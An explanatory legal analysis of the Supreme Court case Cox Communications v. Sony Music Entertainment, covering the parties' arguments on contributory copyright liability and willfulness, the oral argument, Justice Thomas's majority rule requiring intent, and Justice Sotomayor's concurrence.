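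An internal Cox assessment that the labels cited was less damaging than they suggested. It concluded that a customer who reached six notices was most likely infringing, had failed to protect the network with a password, or had been hacked. In the last two cases, the account holder might be innocent.

The labels denied wanting Cox to disconnect people for a few downloads. A Universal Music representative testified that the company did not want anyone terminated, but wanted Cox to work with its subscribers to stop the infringement. The labels said Congress had designed the DMCA's safe harbour for this purpose, and that it left providers free to treat a hospital differently from a household. They argued that Cox had ignored this system to keep collecting fees from infringers, and had no excuse because it readily disconnected customers for not paying their bills.

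Their brief overstated an important point by claiming that Judge O'Grady had found that Cox knew these subscribers were likely to infringe again. Cox had forfeited that issue, but no judge or jury had decided it.

### The willfulness question

Cox argued that a defendant acts willfully only if it knows that its own conduct is illegal or recklessly disregards a high risk that it is. O'Grady had told the jurors they could find willfulness if Cox knew that its subscribers' actions infringed copyrights.

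Contributory liability already required knowledge of the infringement. If the same knowledge also proved willfulness, almost every contributory infringer would face the higher maximum for statutory damages. Cox said that the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, did not allow that knowledge alone to prove willfulness.

The labels answered that Cox had not preserved its objection in the lower courts. They also pointed out that O'Grady had allowed the jury to find willfulness on two other grounds that Cox did not challenge: reckless disregard and willful blindness. On the legal question, they argued that anyone who knowingly helps a customer infringe shows reckless disregard for copyright. They thus came close to accepting that contributory infringement is always willful.

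The justices spent little time on willfulness at oral argument. When Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson raised it, the labels' lawyer, Paul Clement, said that the statute's willfulness requirement applies to the infringement, and that the subscribers were the ones infringing. He compared Cox to an accomplice, who is guilty of murder or manslaughter depending on the killer's state of mind. But Judge O'Grady had asked the jury about Cox's state of mind, so Clement was defending the verdict on a theory the jury had not applied.

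### The government's position

The Solicitor General supported Cox in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2025), as he had when he advised the justices to take the case. According to the legal blog Patently-O's *USDOJ* (2025), the government's earlier brief took a stronger position than any of the courts had.

Malcolm Stewart, a deputy solicitor general, presented the government's view at the oral argument. He said that liability for helping others break the law, in copyright and more generally, is for people who act with that purpose. When Justice Clarence Thomas asked how much to borrow from patent law or the common law, Stewart said the Court should look first to general principles of aiding and abetting. If the justices thought intellectual property was different, he said, they could look to the Patent Act, which does not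 impose liability on someone who sells an ordinary product to a customer they know will misuse it. Stewart thought it would be strange for judges to create a broader rule for copyright than Congress had adopted for patents.

He accepted that a company could be liable for what he called "targeted assistance". If a company gives one person help that it gives nobody else, knowing that this person will use it to break the law, a court can reasonably infer that the company wanted that result. A dance hall owner who hires a band gives this kind of help. Cox, by contrast, sold internet access to anyone who paid.

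The government added in its brief that it would be odd to make communications companies do more to prevent copyright infringement than to prevent terrorism. The labels replied that a provider should also be liable if it gave 13 strikes to people who used its service to promote terrorism.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked Stewart about the ink case, the labels' main Supreme Court precedent. Stewart said that, according to the trial court, the ink was specially made for that type of duplicating machine. The seller had also told the customer to pour it into one of the patent owner's old jars and throw away the jar it came in. The seller was plainly helping the customer evade the patent owner's conditions, so the facts of the case support the labels less than the Court's general language about expecting a customer to infringe does.

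### Briefs from outside groups

The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists more than two dozen briefs from outside groups and individuals. Technology companies, internet providers and civil liberties groups mostly supported Cox, while film, music and publishing organisations supported the labels. Law professors filed on both sides.

The Center for Democracy and Technology joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief supporting Cox (ACLU, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al., v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*, 2025). IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Grants Solicitor General’s Motion to Participate* (2025) reported that civil liberties groups were concerned about the effect on free speech and internet access. X Corp. also backed Cox. It owns the social network formerly called Twitter, so it had an obvious interest in how the justices read *Twitter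 v. Taamneh*. Internet providers filed a joint brief with trade groups including the i2Coalition (2025), which said the Fourth Circuit's decision threatened broadband expansion.

On the labels' side, the Motion Picture Association (2025) argued that the safe harbour encourages internet providers to negotiate with copyright owners, as Clement told the justices. Other supporters said Cox was distorting copyright law by relying on cases from other fields, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Industry Backers Rip Cox's ISP Copyright Liability Theory* (2025).

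### Questions for Cox and the government

The justices heard the case on 1 December 2025, and several asked how far Cox's rule went. Jackson imagined a customer who tells Cox that she is addicted to infringing, has been sued for it before, and can get internet access only from Cox. Rosenkranz called this a difficult hypothetical but said that Cox would not be liable for selling her the service and that the labels could sue her instead.

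Justice Samuel Alito described a hypothetical single-user account that draws 50 notices in six months. The provider does nothing at first, then sends a feeble warning, and 50 more infringements follow. Rosenkranz said that even this would not prove the provider's purpose, because it might have other reasons for keeping the customer.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether Twitter would be liable if it knew someone was using a particular account for child trafficking and left the account open. Rosenkranz called this "a hard case", but again said it would not be. He suggested the Court might someday make an exception for danger to life. By his reasoning, no amount of knowledge would make a provider of ordinary internet access liable.

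Rosenkranz struggled more to explain why a provider would bother to fight piracy if Cox won. When Barrett asked, he said that Cox was "a good corporate citizen". Justice Elena Kagan then got him to agree that even the worst corporate citizen would escape liability under his proposed rule, and that the safe harbour would no longer do anything.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused Cox of doing nothing about most of the infringement. Rosenkranz replied that Cox had sent hundreds of warnings a day and suspended accounts 67,000 times. The Ninth Circuit's test requires a provider to take "simple measures" against infringement it knows about, and Chief Justice John Roberts asked why Cox objected to that test if it already did far more. Rosenkranz conceded that Cox could easily meet the test but said he objected to its legal basis.

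Kavanaugh asked what evidence would show that a provider wanted people to infringe. Rosenkranz suggested an employee who teaches customers how to get BitTorrent, or a tool that hides their addresses from investigators such as MarkMonitor.

Sotomayor asked Stewart the same question about incentives. He admitted that providers would have little economic reason to control infringement, but questioned "whether that's a bad thing". He doubted that a court could ban even a proven repeat infringer from using the internet, so he was wary of pushing providers to impose a similar punishment. The comparison is imperfect, because closing one account does not stop its owner from using the internet elsewhere, and the DMCA lets courts order providers to close infringers' accounts.

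### Questions for the labels

Clement had the most trouble with shared connections. Alito asked what an internet provider should do about a university account with 70,000 users. Clement said the provider should "have a conversation" with the university. Alito replied that if the university found and disconnected a thousand students for infringement, another thousand would start infringing. "I just don't see how it's workable at all," he said.

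Clement then cited hotels, many of which give guests a connection too slow for file sharing. Alito asked whether universities should do the same. Clement said that a university could offer enough speed for most purposes without letting students take full advantage of BitTorrent, adding, "I could live in that world." He also said that the safe harbour gave providers room to treat shared accounts differently. In closing, Rosenkranz called a conversation "a terrible answer" for a company that needs to know its legal obligations and faces enormous damages.

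Sotomayor was uncomfortable with both positions. "We are being put to two extremes here," she said. She could see why a provider that knowingly served an infringing family might be contributing to the infringement, because so few people shared the connection. But she doubted that a provider intended to help infringement when its customer was a regional provider serving 50,000 or 100,000 people. She asked Clement for a rule that would distinguish the two situations.

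Clement replied that he would not "die on the hill of the regional ISPs" (internet service providers) and that the Court could define material contribution to exclude them. But when Sotomayor asked him for a definition, he did not give one, saying the parties had not tried the case that way. He missed an opportunity, because by his own figures a rule limited to households would probably still have covered about 95% of the subscribers.

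Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the evidence met even the labels' own standard. He said the Fourth Circuit had considered the subscribers "in gross" instead of asking what Cox knew about each person. In his view, knowing that someone in a group is infringing did not make it substantially certain that a particular person would. Clement answered that the customer was the account holder, whom Cox also held responsible for unpaid bills, and that Cox had forfeited any challenge on this point.

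Kagan challenged the standard, saying that the Court's recent decisions on aiding and abetting, *Twitter* and *Smith & Wesson*, required a defendant to want the wrong to happen. Those decisions also distinguished between acting and failing to act, and between giving special help and treating everyone alike. She told Clement that the labels failed on all three points. He replied that the Court had not meant to abandon the common law's broader definition of intent.

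Kagan also asked why Cox would keep reading infringement notices if the labels won, since their theory depended on what Cox knew. Clement said that refusing to read them would be willful blindness, which the law treats like knowledge. This was one of his better answers, but a provider that read the notices would still need to work out which customers were likely to infringe again.

Gorsuch suggested a narrower outcome than either side wanted, in which the Court would hold that contributory liability requires purpose and send the case back for the Fourth Circuit to reconsider the evidence. Stewart said that the Court could "absolutely do that", though he preferred a ruling that would protect providers from similar lawsuits. Clement wanted the chance to prove purpose if the Court adopted that standard, and argued that a company whose staff cursed the DMCA was different from one that did its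 best to comply.

Several observers thought a compromise was possible. *Supreme Court Faced with Two Extremes* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, found the justices sceptical of both sides. IPWatchdog's *Cox v. Sony Arguments Signal Justices May Fashion Middle-Ground Liability Test* (2025) expected they might devise their own liability test. Stohr (2025), in *Supreme Court Questions $1 Billion Music Piracy Suit Against Cox*, noted that they could send the case back to the lower courts, which would undo the labels' victory without ending their lawsuit.

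## Why did the Supreme Court rule for Cox?

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 25 March 2026 that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion for seven justices. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but not with the legal rule he set out.

Thomas did not take the middle course that some observers had expected after the oral argument. He held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

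- by showing that the company induced the infringement
- by showing that the company's service is tailored to infringement

The labels had built their case on what Cox knew, and under this rule knowledge alone is not enough.

### Liability that the statute does not mention

Thomas began by noting that the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability. When Congress wants such liability, he reasoned, it ordinarily writes it into the statute. He cited *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), in which the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs could no longer sue people who aided and abetted securities fraud. The five-to-four majority, which included Thomas, held that the statute covered only those who committed the deception themselves.

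Thomas did not go that far in copyright, where the Court had already accepted some secondary liability. He kept the forms that the Court's precedents recognised and was "loath to expand" liability further, which is why he relied almost entirely on Supreme Court cases. Lower courts had developed liability for material contribution, but the Supreme Court had never applied it.

There is evidence that Congress expected contributory liability to continue when it passed the current Copyright Act in 1976. The Act gives copyright owners the exclusive right "to do and to authorize" certain acts. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), by the law professor Tyler Ochoa, recounts that a House committee explained the words "to authorize" as a way to avoid any doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. The committee gave the example of a business that rents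 out lawful copies of films for unauthorised public showings.

The committee's explanation weakens the argument that secondary liability has little basis in the statute. It helps the labels less on knowledge, because the business in the example rents out films for the purpose of infringement.

### *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*

The oldest precedent Thomas cited was the *Ben Hur* case of 1911. The publisher Harper & Brothers held the copyright in Lew Wallace's novel and had licensed two producers to stage it. The Kalem Company hired a writer to read the book and describe some of its scenes, filmed performers acting them out, and sold the fifteen-minute film to wholesalers.

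Kalem argued that it had only sold the film. The appeals court in New York had held that the film itself did not infringe the copyright, but that showing it in a theatre did. Kalem also pointed out that a buyer could use the film innocently, for private entertainment.

The Supreme Court held Kalem liable anyway. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the company "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the use of its film to dramatise the story, and had made the film especially for that use. He contrasted Kalem with someone who sells liquor to a buyer planning to use it illegally. In such cases, courts had held that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge on the part of the seller" was not enough to make the seller responsible.

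Thomas relied on this line to show that knowledge does not prove intent. The word "indifferent" fits Cox fairly well, since the internal emails suggest that its staff wanted the monthly fees and cared little what customers did online. But the line is weaker authority than Thomas implied. Holmes was describing other courts' decisions about liquor, and he did not need them to decide the case because Kalem had advertised the infringing use. He also wrote that the sale of ordinary goods could raise "nice questions", meaning subtle ones, about when a seller becomes an accomplice, and he left those questions open.

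### The Betamax case, *Grokster* and the ink case

Thomas found the same principle in the Court's two modern cases. In the Betamax case, Justice Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for holding a company liable merely because it sold equipment with "constructive knowledge" that customers might copy illegally. In *Grokster*, Justice Souter wrote that failing to take steps against infringement is not enough by itself to make a company liable.

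Constructive knowledge means what a company should know, whereas Cox had received notices about particular accounts. Ochoa accuses Thomas of attacking a "straw man" and overlooking the difference between a product and a service. The labels' case was about whether a provider must cut off ongoing service to a customer once it learns that the customer infringes.

Thomas did not quote another passage from *Grokster* that could have answered part of this objection. In it, Souter wrote that "mere knowledge of infringing potential or of actual infringing uses" would not make a distributor liable. Those words cover infringement that has already happened, although Souter was discussing companies that distribute software rather than sell a continuing service.

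The labels also relied on *Henry v. A.B. Dick*, the 1912 ink case. Thomas treated it as an example of inducement because the Court had described the seller as acting "with the purpose and intent" that the customer infringe. His reading is plausible because, according to the government at oral argument, the seller helped the customer hide the ink's origin.

Thomas did not mention *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories*, a trademark precedent the labels relied on, in which the Court had approved liability for continuing to supply a known infringer. Ochoa considers its test virtually identical to the one Thomas rejected. Thomas could have distinguished the case because trademark law has different purposes from copyright law, but he gave no explanation.

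### A service "tailored to infringement"

Thomas based the second way of proving intent on the Betamax case. He counted a service as tailored to infringement if customers could make no "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful use of it. He took this definition from Justice Ginsburg's concurring opinion in *Grokster*, which quoted the Betamax case.

The phrase "tailored to infringement" was new and has already caused some confusion. Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* treats *Grokster* as a case about a service tailored to infringement, although Thomas used it as his main modern example of inducement.

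The copyright scholar Paul Goldstein objects in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* that the phrase changes the law. The Betamax standard was an objective test meant to stop copyright owners from controlling the sale of ordinary goods, but Thomas turned it into a way of proving what a company intended. Goldstein also considers "tailored" a narrower term, and a service could lack lawful uses even if no one designed it for infringement.

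The change is smaller than Goldstein suggests, because Thomas defined "tailored" using the old standard, and Souter had already interpreted the Betamax case in terms of intent. But Thomas was not entirely consistent, because when he applied the rule, he also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", which sounds like a test of design.

### The parallel with patent law

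Thomas also argued that his two forms of contributory infringement "track" the Patent Act. Congress wrote rules on secondary liability into section 271 of that Act in 1952:

| Copyright after the Cox ruling | Patent Act |
|---|---|
| **Inducement:** the company actively encourages infringement through specific acts | **Section 271(b):** a person "actively induces infringement" of a patent |
| **Service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use | **Section 271(c):** a person sells a material part of an invention, knowing that it is specially made or adapted for infringement and is not an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses |

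Knowledge also matters in patent law, but it is not a substitute for encouraging infringement. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that someone who induces patent infringement must know that the acts they encourage infringe a patent, or be willfully blind to that fact. The government had pointed out that neither part of section 271 covers merely selling an ordinary product to a known infringer.

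According to the patent law scholar Dennis Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, the Supreme Court has tried for decades to treat patent and copyright law in parallel. Justices Stevens and Souter both borrowed from patent law in their opinions in the Betamax and *Grokster* cases.

Ochoa objects that Congress wrote these limits for patents, not copyrights. Stevens himself had acknowledged "substantial differences" between the two laws. Ochoa can explain Thomas's approach only as textualism, the view that judges should follow the words of a statute closely. According to Ochoa, the majority wanted Congress to write the rules on secondary liability, found none in the Copyright Act, and used the limits from the patent statute.

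The Patent Act shows that Congress considered this two-part rule workable for patents, but not whether Congress wanted the same rule for copyright, where it left the matter to the courts.

### How the rule applied to Cox

Thomas applied the rule and found that the labels had no evidence that Cox had promoted its service for piracy. Cox had in fact discouraged infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and closing accounts. He also found that the service was not tailored to infringement, because people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

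In Thomas's view, the Fourth Circuit was wrong to treat knowledge of infringement as enough for liability. It had not found that Cox induced anyone to infringe, and it had not denied that internet access has substantial lawful uses. He called liability based on knowledge "a new form of contributory liability" that rested only on the Fourth Circuit's own precedent.

The *Gershwin* test of knowledge and material contribution dated from 1971, and Ochoa writes that every appeals court to consider the issue had adopted it. Calling the test "new" is misleading because it was new only in the sense that the Supreme Court had never held anyone liable under it.

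Thomas also did not explain why the tort rule about "substantially certain" results, from which the Fourth Circuit had inferred intent, should not apply to copyright. He limited the ways of proving intent to two, neither of which was based on that rule.

The internal emails had been the labels' best evidence, but Thomas mentioned them only when describing the facts. The emails showed that Cox's staff put revenue ahead of enforcement, but not that the staff encouraged customers to infringe. Thomas also rejected the labels' argument based on the DMCA's safe harbour, and Sotomayor and Jackson disagreed with him on that point.

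At oral argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the Court could require proof of purpose and let the Fourth Circuit reconsider the evidence. Thomas's opinion, which Gorsuch joined, instead decided that Cox was not contributorily liable, so the labels did not get the second chance to prove purpose that their lawyer had requested.

### Other companies under the same rule

An internet provider that advertised itself as the best choice for downloading pirated films would probably be liable for inducement, even if most of its customers were law-abiding. The advertisements would be evidence that it wanted people to infringe. Kalem lost for a similar reason.

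A company could be liable without any such advertising if it sold a subscription whose only function was to unlock pirated films, because the service would have no substantial lawful use. Few real services are likely to fail this test. The Betamax passed it even though the appeals court had found that infringement was its most conspicuous or major use.

A provider might receive 100 infringement notices about one household, believe the infringement will continue, and do nothing. It would not be liable under Thomas's rule, because any number of notices would prove only what the provider knows, which is not enough for liability. Before 2026, many courts could have held the same provider liable for material contribution.

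Special help for an infringer is harder to classify. Cox's own lawyer had suggested that a tool for hiding customers' addresses from investigators could be evidence of a bad purpose. But internet access with such a tool would still have lawful uses, so it would not meet Thomas's definition of "tailored to infringement." To hold the provider liable, a court would have to treat the tool as inducement, which Thomas defined as encouraging infringement through specific acts.

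The government had argued that a company's purpose can be inferred when it knowingly gives one wrongdoer help that it gives nobody else. Thomas neither adopted nor rejected this argument. His summary of the conclusion protects a company that is "merely providing a service to the general public", which leaves some room to argue that special help should be treated differently.

It is also uncertain how much evidence a copyright owner needs to prove inducement. In *Grokster*, the Court relied on evidence that the software companies had aimed their products at former Napster users, had not developed filters for infringing files, and earned more advertising revenue the more people used the software. Goldstein calls this evidence "flimsy, indeed passive" and thinks the Cox ruling will give service providers little comfort if failing to install filters can count against them. But failing to filter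 is not enough on its own, so the risk is greater for companies that have also courted infringers.

### What the Court did not decide

Cox had also asked whether knowing about a customer's infringement is enough to make the provider's own infringement willful. Because Cox was not liable, the justices did not answer that question or decide whether Judge O'Grady's jury instruction on willfulness was correct. Ochoa infers from the ruling that such knowledge will not be enough. This prediction is reasonable, because it would be odd for knowledge to increase the damages when it cannot establish liability.

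The Court did not rule on vicarious liability either, because it had refused the labels' petition in June 2025. The Court can decline to hear a case without agreeing with the lower court, so a copyright teacher in Analog's *Observations on Cox v. Sony* (2026) reads too much into the refusal by taking it as a sign that the Fourth Circuit's analysis was sound.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers goods as well as services. The law professor Laura Heymann raises this question in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), noting that Thomas wrote only about services. The rule probably does cover goods, because Thomas built it from cases about films, ink, video recorders and software, and a seller usually has less control over a product after the sale than a provider has over a subscription.

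Read literally, Thomas's opinion rules out liability based on knowledge and material contribution. The Congressional Research Service likewise reads the decision as rejecting every form of contributory liability except the two he listed. Thomas did not mention *Gershwin*, which hundreds of lower courts had relied on, according to Heymann. The law professor Guy Rub writes in *The Cox Shock* (2026) that the ruling seemingly overrules dozens of appeals court precedents, "perhaps unknowingly".

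### Do the precedents support the word "only"?

Earlier cases had established that a company could be liable for inducing infringement or for selling something with no substantial lawful use. As Ochoa points out, the 2026 ruling was the first to make these the only grounds.

Thomas had little direct authority for that limit. Ginsburg had not excluded other grounds in *Grokster*, and she spoke for only three justices. Thomas did not mention Souter's passage leaving room for fault-based rules from the common law. Ochoa complains that Thomas also did not discuss congressional intent, legislative history or public policy, and calls the opinion "nothing more than assertion".

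Some critics of the opinion also doubted the old test. Heymann, who co-wrote a brief in the case, thinks that Cox deserved to win and that intent is the right focus. She finds *Gershwin*'s wording hard to reconcile with the common-law principles in *Grokster*. But she thinks the Supreme Court should have explained how it was treating decades of lower-court decisions instead of ignoring them.

Jonathan Band's paper *Cox v. Sony* (2026) gives the best defence of the majority. Band, a lawyer who had filed a brief on Cox's side for a technology trade association, argues that the Supreme Court had already replaced the knowledge test with a test of culpable intent in *Grokster*, and that the lower courts were wrong to keep applying *Gershwin*. Since *Kalem* also depended on intent, he regards *Gershwin* as the departure from precedent and the Cox ruling as a return to it.

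This is a good answer to the complaint that Thomas upset fifty years of settled law, because lower courts cannot settle a question in a way that contradicts the Supreme Court's decisions. But *Grokster* was less clear than Band suggests. Before the Cox ruling, Marquette Law School's *Copyright and the Restatement of Torts* described a puzzle in Souter's *Grokster* opinion, which cited *Gershwin* but discussed only intentional inducement. If inducement was just one way of satisfying *Gershwin*, it is strange that he required intent, since *Gershwin* mentions only knowledge. If inducement was instead a separate kind of liability, it is strange that he called it contributory infringement.

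Band's argument also supports the requirement of intent, which all nine justices accepted, better than the limit on how to prove intent. Special help for a known infringer could be good evidence of intent even if the company never encouraged infringement and its service had lawful uses. Neither Holmes nor Souter had ruled out such evidence. Holmes had held Kalem liable "on principles recognized in every part of the law", which suggests that the ordinary rules for accomplices apply to copyright too.

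Thomas's reluctance to extend liability without Congress is therefore the stronger basis for the word "only". Ochoa acknowledges that lower courts should find a clear rule relatively easy to apply, but he would still have preferred the approach of Sotomayor and Jackson, who kept the common-law rules on aiding and abetting and found that Cox was not liable under them.

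## Why did two justices accept the result but reject the rule?

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable for its customers' piracy but thought the majority had ruled out far more liability than it needed to. The outcome was unanimous, but only seven justices backed the legal rule that lower courts now have to follow.

Despite her sharp tone, Sotomayor agreed with Justice Thomas on several points. She accepted that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. She also accepted that Cox had not encouraged piracy and that its service was not tailored to it. She objected to the part of Thomas's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court that made encouraging infringement and tailoring a service to it the only two ways to prove intent. She would also have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the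 infringement.

Sotomayor treated knowledge only as possible evidence of intent. The two justices would therefore have changed the lower courts' test of knowledge and material contribution more than Ochoa suggests in describing them as keeping a narrower form of it.

### Common-law liability after *Grokster*

Sotomayor wrote that Thomas's "inflexible limit" appears in neither the Betamax case nor *Grokster*. In *Grokster*, the Ninth Circuit had held that the Betamax rule protected any product with substantial lawful uses, even if the seller wanted people to infringe. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Souter wrote that the Betamax case had not ruled out fault-based liability drawn from the common law. Thomas's rule resembles the Ninth Circuit's mistake, except that it allows two grounds for liability instead of one.

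She also thought it irrelevant that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly. The Court had held in 1984 that the Copyright Act allows such liability by implication, so the statute's silence could not establish the limits of that liability.

This is a good answer to the claim that precedent required Thomas's rule. It does not show that copyright law must include aiding and abetting, because Souter only left that possibility open. Thomas also had some support from *Central Bank*, the securities fraud case. But he did not discuss Souter's passage, so Sotomayor could fairly complain that he had given no "meaningful explanation".

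Justice Gorsuch had seemed open to her view at the oral argument. He mentioned inducement and the lack of any lawful use as ways to prove a seller's purpose, then added, "There may be other ways to infer purpose," according to the Supreme Court's transcript. He later joined the majority opinion, which allows no other ways, and did not write separately to explain why.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*

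Sotomayor took her alternative from two recent decisions on aiding and abetting, both unanimous.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017, in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that lets terrorism victims recover damages from those who knowingly give substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit members and raise money, but had removed too little of the group's content and had recommended it to users through their algorithms.

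Thomas wrote the Court's opinion rejecting the claim. He wrote that a person aids and abets a wrong by consciously and culpably taking part in it to help "make it succeed". The companies had offered the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms recommended all kinds of content in the same way. Because the relatives had not connected that service to the nightclub attack, they would have needed to show help so "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" that the companies could be held liable for the group's attacks in general.

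In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over shootings by drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they aided and abetted illegal gun sales. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to impose tighter controls on those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

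Justice Elena Kagan wrote that these allegations were not enough because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers generally sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers. Mexico did not allege that the manufacturers treated lawbreaking dealers differently from honest ones.

Both claims failed before trial because the complaints did not describe aiding and abetting. The labels suing Cox had a trial record and a jury verdict, and could also connect Cox's service more closely to the infringement. Kagan said at oral argument that the infringement notices took the case "a step further" than *Twitter*. Cox's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, repeated that Cox, unlike Twitter, could not see what its customers were doing.

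### The gun and the known shooter

Sotomayor agreed with the Fourth Circuit that knowing a result is substantially certain can count as intending it, even if the defendant doesn't want it to happen. For example, a court could hold someone liable for aiding and abetting a shooting if they gave the shooter the gun knowing for certain that the shooter would use it to shoot somebody, even if they would have preferred that nobody be shot.

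Neither of Thomas's two routes covers this kind of intent in copyright cases. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the outcome but accuse the majority of mangling "the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

Sotomayor required fairly specific knowledge before a court could infer intent this way. A gun seller who knows only that some customers will commit crimes does not intend any of those crimes. She put Cox closer to that seller than to the person who arms a known shooter.

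Others had applied aiding-and-abetting law to Cox and reached the opposite conclusion. The Fourth Circuit compared Cox to a friend who lends a burglar a hammer. The law professor Boyden (2025) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that aiding and abetting requires knowledge, and that the jury had ample evidence of it. Sotomayor acknowledged that the doctrine does not produce "crisp, bright-line distinctions", so her approach would have given internet providers less certainty than Thomas's rule.

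### A connection is not a person

Sotomayor gave two reasons why Cox did not intend to aid infringement. One was that selling internet access is not inherently culpable, since most internet traffic is lawful. She quoted *Smith & Wesson*, where the Court wrote that "routine and general activity" is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting even if it occasionally assists a crime.

Sotomayor also reasoned that Cox did not know who would infringe, because an infringement notice identifies an internet connection but not the person using it. She called this gap in the labels' evidence "fatal".

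She applied this reasoning to a family home. After three notices, she wrote, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household was responsible, or whether the infringer was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It was therefore unreasonable to infer that Cox intended to help that person infringe.

Sotomayor thus accepted, at least for this example, the prediction Cox had disputed too late in the lower courts. The prediction is debatable after only three notices, but she thought Cox should win even if it was correct.

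A regional internet provider that buys access from Cox and resells it to thousands of people was an easier example. Cox can be sure that someone on such a connection will infringe, but it doesn't know who, or how to stop them without cutting off everyone else. Sotomayor compared the regional provider to the wholesalers in *Smith & Wesson*, which bought lawful products and resold them to both honest and dishonest dealers. Cox had no more control over the regional provider than the manufacturers had over those wholesalers. She took the same view of connections that serve university housing, hospitals and military bases.

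Her argument is less convincing for the home. At the oral argument, Rosenkranz said that even there Cox did not know the infringer's identity, and Sotomayor asked, "Why does that matter?" She suggested that Cox knew someone in the home was infringing and was supplying that person with the tool, whatever the others were doing. She later answered in her written opinion that aiding and abetting "often" requires the defendant to know who commits the wrong, but "often" leaves room for exceptions. Someone who gives a gun to two brothers, certain that one of them will use it to commit murder, could hardly escape liability by not knowing which one.

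The family, by contrast, also uses its connection for work, school and everything else, and only one person may be infringing. Cox does not know who that person is, which matters mainly because Cox cannot cut off the infringer without cutting off the rest of the family. That inability, together with the ordinary nature of the service, is a better reason not to infer intent than anonymity alone.

### The Fourth Circuit's "specific users"

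The Fourth Circuit had described the evidence very differently, writing in a passage Ochoa quotes that Cox "traced those instances to specific users" and continued to serve them despite believing they would infringe again. Rosenkranz told the justices there was "literally not a single place in this record" where anyone had identified a specific individual.

The Fourth Circuit (2024) had based its test on what Cox knew about "particular subscribers", meaning account holders. The phrase "specific users" changed the test to what Cox knew about the individuals using those accounts, which the notices could not tell it.

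Cox's employees sometimes ignored this difference too. In the email, the employee wrote that the customer who paid $317.63 a month "will likely fail again" and proposed giving "him" another chance. A jury could reasonably conclude that the employee thought the account holder was the infringer. But the email does not show how the employee would have known that, and "likely" is weaker than "substantially certain".

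The labels had some reason to feel unfairly treated. When the case went to trial in 2019, no court had required them to identify the person using each connection, and the Fourth Circuit's 2018 decision against Cox had focused on subscribers. Sotomayor still ruled against them because they had not identified those users, and she did not propose a new trial. A new trial probably would not have helped them much, because MarkMonitor's software could not trace infringement beyond an IP address.

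### Evidence that might have been enough

A customer's confession would be the clearest way to meet Sotomayor's standard. At oral argument, Jackson described an imaginary customer who admits to being addicted to infringing, and asked whether general principles of aiding and abetting would make Cox liable for serving her. Sotomayor's opinion, which Jackson joined, does not decide the question, but Cox would know that this customer was the person infringing, not just that someone had used her connection to infringe.

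The main approaches would treat four kinds of customer or provider differently:

| | Fourth Circuit | Sotomayor | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family home with repeated notices | Liable if the provider knows that more infringement is substantially certain | Not liable on the notices alone | Not liable |
| A regional provider with repeated notices | Probably the same test | Not liable on the notices alone | Not liable |
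| A customer who says that she will keep infringing | Liable | Possibly liable | Not liable |
| A provider that advertises its service for piracy | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Cox might have had evidence of this kind in its own records. Under its thirteen-strike procedure, customers who had drawn enough complaints had to phone Cox before it would restore their service. If a customer had admitted on one of these calls to downloading the music and refused to stop, Cox would have known much more than it could learn from a notice. Even then, Sotomayor might have found providing ordinary internet access too routine to count as culpable help.

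Special treatment of infringers would also have strengthened the case against Cox. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company sold a doctor far more morphine than a medical practice could use, and the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Rosenkranz cited this case at oral argument to show that an ongoing relationship with a customer does not by itself create liability. Sotomayor answered that the drug company had known the doctor would supply the drugs illegally, and asked how Cox's situation was different. Rosenkranz replied that, as the Court had explained in *Smith & Wesson*, the drug company was culpable because it had stimulated further sales and treated this buyer differently from others.

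Cox had given some repeat infringers a clean slate, but its procedure was lenient towards nearly everyone. The labels would have had a better case if Cox had offered infringers a service or protection it did not offer law-abiding customers.

### What is the safe harbour for?

The justices also disagreed about the DMCA's safe harbour for providers that terminate repeat infringers' accounts. The labels argued that this defence assumes a provider can be liable for continuing to serve such customers. Without that liability, a provider would have little reason to disconnect anyone to qualify for the safe harbour.

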